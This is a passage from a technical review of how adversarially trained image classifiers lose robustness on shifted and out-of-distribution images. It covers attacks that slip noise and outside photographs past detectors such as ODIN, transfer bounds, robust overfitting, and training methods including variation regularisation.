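Sehwag and colleagues found that attacks starting from out-of-distribution images succeed up to four times as often as attacks starting from in-distribution ones. This ratio compares two different tasks. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep predicting the correct label of a CIFAR-10 image throughout the ball around it, so an attacker has to overcome that label, whereas an out-of-class image has no correct label to overcome.

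Even an ideal classifier could score badly. Suppose it gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% on an image of noise. An attack that raised one logit by 0.1 would lift that class to about 11% and make it the predicted label. The attack would count as a success, although the classifier would be almost as unsure as before.

The real network, by contrast, was confidently wrong when attacks on noise succeeded. Its average confidence in the target class was 86%, compared with 81% for successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images. A system that relied on confidence to spot unfamiliar images would probably have accepted many of the attacked noise images.

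Still, the attacks on outside images had a head start. If the predicted class has probability p and the other nine classes share the rest equally, its logit exceeds each of theirs by

$$\ln\frac{9p}{1-p}$$

The next table roughly estimates the gap the attacker has to close, using the network's average confidence before the attack. It also lists the success rates for harder and easier targets at budget 8.

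| Source | Average confidence before attack | Estimated logit gap | Success, least likely class | Implied success, other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 4.8 | 5.1% | 25% |
| MNIST digits | 81% | 3.6 | 0.0% | 6% |
| ImageNet | 74% | 3.2 | 4.9% | 50% |
| Internet photographs | 74% | 3.2 | 12.2% | 51% |
| VOC12 | 75% | 3.3 | 11.3% | 60% |
| Gaussian noise | 52% | 2.3 | 7.1% | 98% |

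The gap is smallest for noise, the easiest source to attack, and larger for CIFAR-10 images than for the outside photographs. This fits the idea that part of the difference comes from the starting point. The digits are an exception, because their gap is smaller than that of CIFAR-10 images even though they are much harder to push to a chosen class. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the digits' particular structure was responsible but did not test this.

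When the attacker had to reach the class with the lowest predicted probability, the success rate for ImageNet images and noise was almost the same as for CIFAR-10 images. For VOC12 and internet photographs, it was still about double the CIFAR-10 rate. This might suggest that the large differences for random targets arise because some of those targets are easy to reach.

The last column of the table points the other way. A random target is one of nine classes, and the least likely class is one of those nine. If the random targets were evenly spread, the average success rate for the other eight can be worked out from the two published figures. For noise it is

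$$\frac{9\times 87.9 - 7.1}{8} \approx 98.0$$

An attacker who starts from noise can therefore reach almost any class except the least likely one, while an attacker who starts from a CIFAR-10 image reaches each of the corresponding eight classes only about a quarter of the time. The least likely class is hard to reach from every source at this budget. With a budget of 16, attacks reached it from 48.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 53.9% of ImageNet images, 74.2% of VOC12 images and every noise image. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, attacks reached the least likely class from none of the digits but from at least 92% of images from each outside source, even at the training budget.

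Adversarially trained models do lose protection on these images, but how much they lose depends heavily on the target class and the source of the images. The target success rate matters only for an attacker who wants a particular label. An attacker who wants the system to accept an image it should reject can use any class. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a measure suited to that case, the highest confidence in any class that an attack can produce near the original image.

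### Getting past the detectors

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked systems that try to reject out-of-class images. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced, rejects an image if the classifier's highest softmax probability is too low. To separate ID from OOD images better, it first divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the image to raise the top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD ones.

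On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from each outside source. After an attack with a budget of 8, it missed 68.8% of ImageNet images and 81.6% of internet photographs. With a budget of 16, it missed 97.4% of ImageNet images and 99.8% of digits. The attack only pushed each image toward a random class, without taking the detector into account, and the resulting high confidence was enough to get most images past ODIN.

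Noise was an exception on this network, a DenseNet. ODIN missed only 4.2% of the attacked noise images at budget 16, but on a WideResNet it missed nearly all of them.

A second detector, based on a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on synthetic outliers, missed at most 47.5% of attacked images, even when the attacker could change them without limit. This figure overstates the detector's robustness, because such an attacker could replace the image with an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector would accept 95% of the time. The attack must therefore have failed to find changes that work, and Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave it too little information.

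Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, followed up by attacking the classifier and detector together. They counted an attack as a success only if the image passed the detector and was classified as the target class. When the classifier was an undefended WideResNet and the attack budget was 8, each of six detectors missed at least 82% of the attacked ImageNet images, and nearly all of those were classified as the target class.

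With an adversarially trained network and ODIN, 49.2% of attacked ImageNet images passed the detector, and only 20.0% both passed it and changed the predicted class. But ODIN also wrongly accepted 72.8% of unaltered ImageNet images, up from 24.7% with the undefended network. The attack therefore made images less likely to be accepted, probably because it has to move each image away from the class the network currently favours, and many images end up between classes, where confidence is low.

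The same experiments show that a low target success rate can be misleading. Attacks on digits both passed ODIN and reached the target only 3.6% of the time, but ODIN accepted 77.9% of unaltered digits.

All four detectors that relied on the classifier's outputs or features, including ODIN, missed more unaltered ImageNet images after adversarial training than before. An operator who adds adversarial training to a system with a detector should therefore measure detection again on both clean and attacked images.

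### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later papers mostly report AUROC or FPR95 rather than target success, which avoids having to choose a target. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tested a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The detector used GEN, which scores images by how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities across the classes. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and could alter the outside images to look familiar, the CIFAR-10 images to look unfamiliar, or both. The table gives the AUROC.

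| Outside images | No attack | Outside images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Textures | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| MNIST digits | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Averaged over the six datasets, the AUROC fell from 0.72 without an attack to 0.60 when only the outside images were attacked. When both kinds of image were attacked, it fell to 0.46, which is slightly worse than guessing. Digits were barely distinguishable from CIFAR-10 images even without an attack, which agrees with the high miss rate Song and colleagues found.

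Undefended networks do far worse under attack. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks on outside images from the same six sources. When an attacker altered the outside images, GEN's average AUROC was 0.57 at a budget of 2/255, 0.24 at 4/255 and 0.04 at 8/255. ODIN's AUROC fell to 0.06 at 8/255, and its FPR95 was almost 100%. The best of the 2024 and 2025 detectors they tested reached only 0.20.

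Compared with the 0.60 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured with the same score and budget, these results suggest that adversarial training carries a good deal of protection over to out-of-class images. But detection is already poor without any attack, with an AUROC of 0.72. Both papers used ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, which are much smaller than the models at the top of RobustBench, so the figures for those models could differ.

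## Why the robustness does not carry over

Researchers have proposed several reasons why adversarially trained models lose robustness on out-of-distribution inputs. Most of the evidence for these reasons comes from theory and small experiments, so it is weaker than the evidence that the models lose robustness.

### Protection ends at the edge of the ball

Adversarial training lowers the loss inside the balls around the training images and does not directly constrain the network anywhere else. Suppose a network correctly labels every image within 8/255 of a photograph. If a change in lighting moves the pixel values by up to 3/255, an attacker can add up to 5/255 more without leaving the ball. Adding 6/255 may produce an image outside it, where the network may no longer give the correct label.

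Common shifts change pixels by much more than the perturbation budget. Halving an image's contrast around mid-grey, for example, moves a pixel from 200 to 164, a change of 36 steps. Networks still keep much of their robustness on such images, so the effect of training must extend some way beyond the balls around the training images.

A transfer bound limits how bad the result can be. It relates the robust risk (the average loss under attack) on a new distribution T to the robust risk on the old distribution S. The simplest version uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁. To compute it, pair up the images of the two distributions so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. W₁ is that average. Assume that paired images have the same label, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that it changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then

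$$R^{\text{rob}}_{T}(f) \;\le\; R^{\text{rob}}_{S}(f) + K\,W_1(S,T)$$

The proof compares a pair of images x and x′ under the same perturbation δ. The perturbed images x + δ and x′ + δ are exactly as far apart as x and x′, so their losses differ by at most K times that distance. This holds for every δ, so the worst-case losses also differ by at most that much, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for the loss without an inner attacker, to bound how much risk changes between rounds of adversarial training.

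The bound is vacuous once its right-hand side reaches 1, because the risk can't exceed 1, and a small shift is enough to get it there. If the loss is 0 at one image and 1 at another a distance r away, K must be at least 1/r, so any shift with a W₁ of r or more makes the bound vacuous. With r = 16/255, K is at least about 16, and a shift that moves images by 36/255 on average adds more than 2 to the bound. A bound this loose is compatible with the losses researchers measure but can't predict them.

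K is so large because it describes the steepest point anywhere. *TAROT* (2025), a method for adapting robust models to new domains, instead uses a constant L that measures how steeply the network's scores change near actual images. Its bound on robust risk in the original domain includes the term 2εL/ρ, where ε is the perturbation budget and ρ is the margin by which the correct class should lead. With ε = 8/255 and ρ = 1, once L reaches about 16, that term alone makes the bound vacuous.

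### Does an attacker make transfer harder?

Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, derive a more general bound. It holds with high probability for every model f in a chosen class, such as all networks of one design:

$$R^{\text{rob}}_{T}(f) \le R^{\text{rob}}_{S}(f) + \mathrm{disc}(S,T) + \lambda + 2M\,(\mathfrak{R}_S + \mathfrak{R}_T) + \text{sampling error}$$

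The discrepancy, disc(S, T), is the largest difference between how much any two models disagree under attack on S and how much the same two disagree on T. If some pair disagrees on 10% of attacked images from S and 60% from T, the discrepancy is at least 0.5. Estimating it requires no labels. The term λ combines the errors of the best robust models for S and T with their disagreement, so it is small only if models that suit one distribution also suit the other. M is the largest possible loss. The two ℜ terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well pairs of models can match random noise on the available images.

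This bound is also vacuous for very flexible networks. If some pair of models can produce any pattern of agreement and disagreement under attack, each complexity is about one half, and with M = 1 the two together add 2 to the bound. Large image networks are extremely flexible, at least without an attacker. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) repeated a known experiment in which a network learns to fit ImageNet photographs with randomly shuffled labels.

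Deng and colleagues use the bound to argue that robustness is harder to transfer than ordinary accuracy. They state that, for linear models, the complexity is always greater with an attacker than without one, but the lower limit they prove doesn't establish this. When the weights are constrained by a p-norm with p between 1 and 2, the theorem shows only that the complexity with an attacker is at least as large. When p is above 2, the term added to the ordinary complexity is negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out a smaller value. Greater complexity raises only the upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss may be well below that bound.

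Their experiments on five collections of digits show that the difficulty of the new images can matter more than their distance from the training images. A network adversarially trained on MNIST had 98.3% robust accuracy there but 31.9% on MNIST-M, which places the same digits on coloured backgrounds. A network trained on MNIST-M had 76.8% robust accuracy on MNIST-M and 94.5% on MNIST. Robustness fell in one direction and rose in the other, although the discrepancy between the two collections is the same in both directions. Plain digits are easier to read than digits on a busy background.

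### Robust learning needs more data

A network can also fail to learn a robust rule because it has seen too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, it had about 87% clean accuracy but 47% robust accuracy.

To explain the gap, they analysed two classes of random points with d coordinates. One class is centred at θ and the other at −θ, where each coordinate of θ is about 1 in magnitude. Every coordinate of a point also has noise of size σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant. When d is large, the noise hides the signal in any single coordinate, but all d coordinates together still reveal the class.

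Without an attacker, one labelled example x is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Multiplying x by its label, +1 or −1, gives a weight vector w. A new point's score is its inner product with w, and the sign of the score determines its predicted class. The signal contributes about d to the score, while the noise contributes a smaller amount, about σ²√d = c²d.

An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise of size σ, so the reduction is roughly εdσ, or cε·d^(5/4). For a fixed ε, this eventually exceeds the signal as d grows. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The signal then wins when

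$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, √d is about 55, but this is not an estimate of how many examples are needed, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified.

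The proof is relevant to distribution shift because it needs only one fixed perturbation per class. Adding the same faint pattern to every image of a class would degrade the classifier's performance, even without an attacker who studies the classifier.

How much data robustness requires depends on the distribution, however. In a second model of the data, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 does not. The pixels of MNIST digits are mostly black or white, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

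The extra examples don't all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part that measures whether predictions change under perturbation. Only the accuracy part depends on labels. But in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove for similar Gaussian and binary models that additional data can widen the gap in clean test error between robust and ordinary classifiers before it narrows.

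A shortage of data explains low robustness on ordinary test images better than it explains the further loss under shift. The BDM model was trained on 50 million synthetic images, more than 800 times the size of CIFAR-10, and its robustness still fell 26 points on shifted images. More examples from the same distribution make a model more robust on ordinary images, but they don't include shifts such as fog.

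### Robust overfitting

Long training can make the shortage worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust error on test images falls for a while and then rises, even as robust error on the training images keeps falling. Ordinary networks seldom get worse in this way. The table compares the lowest robust error during training with the error at the end.

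| Dataset and budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, l-infinity 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, l2 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% robust error reported for the newer TRADES method on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes the lowest errors slightly optimistic. An operator can avoid this by choosing the stopping point with separate validation images.

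These networks overfit to attacked versions of particular training images. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't measure overfitting to the attack method. Rice and colleagues distinguish their finding from "catastrophic overfitting", a separate failure that occurs in training with single-step attacks.

Early stopping seems to improve robustness on shifted images only as much as the improvement on ordinary images would predict. Li and colleagues included the early-stopped CIFAR-10 model in their benchmark. Its robust accuracy was 53.5% on ordinary images and 32.1% on shifted ones, close to the 32.9% that the linear trend predicts from its robust accuracy on ordinary images.

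### Norm balls cover different changes

Unseen attacks can succeed on ordinary images because they use changes that the training never included. On CIFAR-10, neither the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 nor the l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. An l2 attacker can change one of an image's 3,072 values about 16 times as much as an l-infinity attacker can, but can't change all of them by 8/255.

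The two balls partly overlap. The l-infinity ball contains every l2 change up to a length of 0.031. The l2 ball contains every l-infinity change up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Even perfect training on one ball would therefore guarantee protection against the other norm only up to these small budgets.

A linear classifier shows how training against one norm can leave a weakness under another. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An l-infinity attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and an l2 attacker by ε times the l2 length of the weight vector. Suppose two classifiers each have weights that add up to 1, but one puts all its weight on a single pixel value and the other spreads it evenly over all 3,072.

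| Weights | Largest drop, l-infinity 8/255 | Largest drop, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All on one value | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly | 0.031 | 0.009 |

If both classifiers start with the same score, l-infinity training does not favor either, even though one is 55 times more vulnerable to the l2 attack.

The benchmark results fit this account reasonably well. Among the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, Li and colleagues found that a ten-point gain in in-distribution robustness was associated with a gain of about 6.6 points against the two norm-bounded unseen attacks. The gain was only 3.7 points against the other four unseen attacks, which include colour changes and displaced pixels.

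The geometry can't be the whole explanation, because models keep more robustness outside the balls than it guarantees. It also doesn't explain why robustness drops when the attacker keeps the same norm but raises the budget from 8/255 to 12/255. In that case, the larger ball contains the smaller one, and training covered only perturbations within the smaller ball.

### Confidence far from the data

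Out-of-class images can be far from any training example, and most image networks have no built-in tendency to give low-confidence predictions there. The reason is the ReLU, a common component that outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

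Suppose a network takes one number x and has two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), which are the logits of classes 1 and 2. All the training data lies between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the logits are equal and the confidence is 50%. From x = 1 upwards, h₂ is 0, so the logit of class 1 is larger by x. The confidence in class 1 is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10, although no training example is anywhere near 10.

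The same happens in any two-class ReLU network. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in the last one. In that region the difference between the logits is αg + b, where g and b are constants, and the confidence in class 1 is

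$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha g + b)}}$$

If g is positive, the exponential shrinks towards 0 as α grows, and p₁ approaches 1. If g is negative, p₁ approaches 0 and the confidence in class 2 approaches 1. The argument fails only if g is 0.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the result for any number of classes and almost every input, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Adversarial training changes the weights but leaves the network piecewise linear, so the theorem applies to robust models too. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only means that α has to be larger.

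Hein and colleagues also measured how much random noise images have to be scaled up before a network is 99.9% confident in its prediction. For ordinarily trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN.

Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values can't exceed 1. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. At a scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to 1, so the images are nearly white, with scattered dark or coloured pixels.

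A model can therefore be highly confident on valid images far from the data, but it isn't always. The adversarially trained WideResNet that Sehwag and colleagues tested, for example, averaged only 52% confidence on unattacked noise.

Radial basis function networks behave differently because each training point's contribution to the logits fades with distance. Far from all the data, every logit approaches 0, so the class probabilities approach equal values, which is 10% each for ten classes. Hein and colleagues also prove this, but considered it an open problem to obtain the same guarantee for a class of neural networks.

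### Features that depend on the training data

A feature can withstand every small perturbation of the training images and still predict the label poorly on other data. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The background is a spurious feature, since it correlates with the label but doesn't determine it. It also covers much of the picture, and a small perturbation can't easily turn a lake into a forest.

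Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine when training on perturbed data makes a classifier depend more on spurious features. In their data model, a core feature always matches the label, and a spurious feature matches it in a fraction ζ of the training data. They train a linear classifier, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

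A simplified example shows the main effect. Suppose the core feature is centred at +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the spurious feature at +2 or −2. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves both towards the wrong class. In examples where the two features agree, the core signal shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and the spurious signal from 2 to 1.5. The spurious signal goes from twice to three times the strength of the core signal, which encourages the second classifier to rely on it more. If the core feature starts out stronger, the same attack increases the core feature's relative strength instead.

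The analysis is consistent with this pattern. Both l2 and l∞ perturbations could lower accuracy on the balanced data when the correlation was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate. But l∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the core feature was easier to separate, even under a strong correlation. They also helped over a broad range of settings when the correlation was moderate. This is probably because the attack strengthens the misleading signal in examples where the two features indicate different labels, and a moderate correlation leaves more of those examples to learn from.

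Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. The separability of core and spurious features is difficult to measure in real photographs, so an operator can't yet use the theory to predict what will happen to a particular model.

A related explanation is that adversarial perturbations and natural variation point in different directions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2018) built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Because they knew how every letter was made, they could find the closest point to any attacked image on the manifold, their term for the set of valid letters. The closest letter was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

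Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors within the manifold, using attacks that changed meaningful details, such as the tail of a handwritten 8. They found that resistance to these attacks is essentially ordinary generalisation, which improves with more training images. With the same network and training method, more images did not change resistance to regular attacks. Training against pixel noise may therefore offer little protection against an unfamiliar font or handwriting style. The experiments used small images, and fog or a new camera may produce pictures outside the training manifold altogether.

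Unfamiliar images may also leave the classes closer together inside the network. Khaitan and Banerjee measured how differently each pair of classes activates a network's connections. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, the average separation fell from 0.365 to 0.064 in an Inception network, from 0.227 to 0.078 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.121 to 0.034 in a vision transformer. If the classes are closer together, a smaller perturbation may move an image from one to another, which would fit the finding that robust models are more fragile on shifted images. This evidence is indirect because the networks had ordinary training and nobody attacked the images. The renditions also cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which may account for part of the difference.

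### When adversarial training helps under shift

Adversarial training sometimes raises clean accuracy on shifted data, so it can't always favour fragile features. One reason for the gain is that a small natural shift is itself a perturbation. If every new image lies within ε of an old one with the same label, the clean error on the new images can't exceed the robust error on the old ones. Deng and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers, with an extra term for the part of the shift that perturbations of size ε can't account for.

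In their digit experiments, each of the five collections served once as the training set, with the other four as new domains, for a total of 20 transfers. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy in ten transfers and lowered it in the other ten. The table shows the average change over the four new domains, along with the two most extreme cases.

| Training set | Average change in clean accuracy | Best case | Worst case |
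|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +8.8 points | +14.8 (MNIST-M) | +3.4 (SVHN) |
| USPS | +0.7 | +5.3 (MNIST) | −1.7 (MNIST-M) |
| MNIST-M | −1.8 | +2.9 (USPS) | −7.0 (SVHN) |
| SynthDigits | −1.9 | +1.3 (MNIST) | −8.9 (SVHN) |
| SVHN | −2.6 | +2.3 (USPS) | −5.4 (SynthDigits) |

Networks trained on the plain digits of MNIST gained the most, and those trained on more varied images mostly lost a little. This may be because perturbations supply variety that plain digits lack. By contrast, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in all 20 transfers, though sometimes by less than a point.

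Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, found clearer gains in audio. They trained networks on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested them on soundscapes from microphones left in the field, where wind and the calls of other species overlap. Over seven test sets, adversarial training raised mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned prototypes.

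With adversarial training, AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on a noisy test set called PER, but it didn't improve on NBP, where ordinary training had already reached 0.68. Improvements tended to be larger on test sets further from the training data, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.75 for two kinds of adversarial training, but seven test sets are too few to establish a trend. The adversarial training also perturbed the network's weights, which ordinary training did not, so the attacks on the inputs may not account for all of the improvement.

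Resistance to attacks also improved, but the amount depended on the attack. Against attacks meant to distort the network's internal features, AudioProtoPNet kept 56% of its performance at a budget of 0.05, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Attacks that directly targeted the classification did far more damage. At a budget of 0.01, the model kept about 15%, compared with 3% after ordinary training. At 0.05 and above, it kept less than 1%, even though it had trained with a budget of 0.1. This may be partly because training used single-step attacks, while testing used ten-step PGD. Better accuracy on new recordings therefore doesn't show that a model can resist attacks on those recordings.

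### Matching the causes to the inputs

For shifted images, the used-up budget and the dependence on training features are the most plausible causes, and an operator can partly tell them apart by measuring clean accuracy. At new wildlife camera sites, clean accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the networks had learned features specific to the old sites, such as backgrounds. On tissue images from a new hospital, clean accuracy fell only slightly while robust accuracy fell sharply. The features still worked, but the new images were probably closer to the boundaries between classes.

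Unseen attacks start from ordinary test images, so unfamiliar scenes and distance from the data can't explain why they succeed. The best-supported cause is the mismatch between the new attack and the perturbation ball used in training. Too little data and robust overfitting also lower robustness, but they lower it against the training attack too.

The training objective doesn't constrain how the network responds to out-of-class images. Attacks on Gaussian noise usually succeeded even with the same norm and budget as in training, so a mismatch of norms can't be the main problem. The ReLU theorem explains why distance alone doesn't lower a network's confidence, but the network in those tests had low confidence on noise until the attack raised it. The missing constraint around out-of-class images explains this better.

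## What broader training recovers, and when to reject instead

When a model loses robustness on unfamiliar inputs, its operator can retrain it to label more of them correctly or have the system reject them. Retraining is preferable where it works, but most of the training changes that Li and colleagues compared in OODRobustBench improved out-of-distribution robustness only about as much as the models' higher in-distribution robustness predicted.

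### More data, augmentation and larger models

The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, before and after each change. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10 models and the last two for ImageNet models, all trained against l-infinity attacks.

| Change | In-distribution | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic images (WideResNet-70-16) | 57.2 → 66.2 | 35.9 → 42.8 | 29.4 → 33.7 |
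| Adding real images (same network) | 57.2 → 66.0 | 35.9 → 42.6 | 29.4 → 34.0 |
| Random cropping → TrivialAugment (WideResNet-34-10) | 52.4 → 54.2 | 31.6 → 32.9 | 26.5 → 28.6 |
| Random cropping → IDBH (same network) | 52.4 → 55.6 | 31.6 → 33.0 | 26.5 → 28.6 |
| 36 million → 415 million parameters (WideResNets) | 60.9 → 64.8 | 38.5 → 41.4 | 33.6 → 33.9 |
| ResNet-152 → ViT-B | 43.6 → 45.9 | 14.1 → 18.0 | 17.2 → 23.0 |
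| ResNet-152 → Swin-B | 43.6 → 56.3 | 14.1 → 21.5 | 17.2 → 27.0 |

Extra training data is the clearest example of out-of-distribution robustness rising about as much as the in-distribution gain predicts. Synthetic images raised in-distribution robustness by 9.0 points. For a gain of that size, the trend lines predict increases of 6.4 points on shifted images and 4.2 under unseen attacks, and the measured increases were 6.9 and 4.3. Real images did about as well as synthetic ones.

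Increasing model size helps with shifted images but hardly at all with unseen attacks, where eleven times as many parameters added 0.3 points of robustness. Architecture matters more. The vision transformer ViT-B was 2.3 points more robust than ResNet-152 in-distribution but 5.7 points more robust under unseen attacks, although it is also the larger network.

TrivialAugment, another scheme for varying the training images, scored nearly as well as IDBH. It is the safer choice because Li and colleagues saw models trained with IDBH collapse under noise but didn't see this with TrivialAugment.

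Methods designed for fog, noise and similar corruptions cannot replace adversarial training. CARD-Deck, the leading method on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, had 83.5% clean accuracy on shifted images, compared with 76.0% for BDM, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% under attack.

### Four methods that beat the trend

Four changes to adversarial training itself did better than the trend line predicts. The next table compares each with the ordinary adversarial training baseline that Li and colleagues chose for it. The last two columns give effective robustness, the distance above or below the trend line.

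| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, shifted images | Robust, unseen attacks | Effective, shifted | Effective, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation regularisation (VR) | 86.5 → 72.7 | 31.6 → 31.8 | 26.5 → 34.7 | +1.5 | +6.6 |
| Hypersphere embedding (HE) | 85.3 → 85.1 | 32.1 → 32.5 | 27.9 → 46.2 | −0.7 | +16.2 |
| Max-margin training (MMA) | 80.4 → 84.4 | 22.2 → 24.7 | 21.8 → 35.1 | 0.0 | +10.7 |
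| Adaptive smoothing (AS) | 91.1 → 95.2 | 42.6 → 43.3 | 34.0 → 46.7 | −1.0 | +9.4 |

The large gains are all under unseen attacks. On shifted images, HE, MMA and AS are on or slightly below the line, so they help little with problems like fog or a new camera.

MMA gives each training image its own perturbation budget to push the decision boundary as far from the image as possible. AS mixes the outputs of a robust classifier with those of a more accurate ordinary one. The table does not compare AS with the strongest available baseline. Compared with BDM, AS gains 11 points under unseen attacks and loses 1 point on shifted images.

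VR penalises a network whose outputs vary a lot within the perturbation ball, even if every output is correct. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(z(x'),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

where z(x) is the vector of logits, S(x) is the set of allowed perturbed versions of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second, the variation, is the largest distance between the logits at any two points in the ball.

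Suppose two networks each classify images into two classes. On a clean image, network A's correct logit leads by 4, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change that lead by up to 3. Network B's correct logit leads by 2, and the same attacker can change that lead by up to 1. Both worst-case leads are 1, so the usual adversarial loss is the same for both networks. VR favours B because its logits vary only a third as much. If an attack's effect grows in proportion to its budget, an attacker with 12/255 can change A's lead by 4.5, which is enough to cause an error, but B's by only 1.5. B's smaller lead on the clean image also suggests why VR lowers clean accuracy.

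The supporting theorem concerns a wider set of perturbations, T, that contains S. The worst point in T and the worst point in S both lie in T, so their logits can't be further apart than the variation over T. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of distance between logits, the robust risk under T exceeds the risk under S by at most ρ times that variation. A trainer who doesn't know T can't compute the variation over T and can only hope that reducing the variation over S also reduces it over T.

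Dai and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and norm balls, the variation over T is at most a constant multiple of the variation over S. For deep networks they have only measurements. In hundreds of saved ResNet-18 networks, the variation over T stayed below a linear function of the variation over S with a fairly small slope, but they checked only l-infinity and l2 balls.

In their own tests of a WideResNet-28-10, VR raised accuracy against the most damaging of several attacks on each image from 1.1% to 14.7%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 72.7%. On shifted images, Li and colleagues found that VR added 0.3 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by 12 points. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against attacks that change over time, notes that stronger regularisation of this kind generally lowers clean accuracy further, and that researchers have little understanding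 of which other attacks a given defence will cover.

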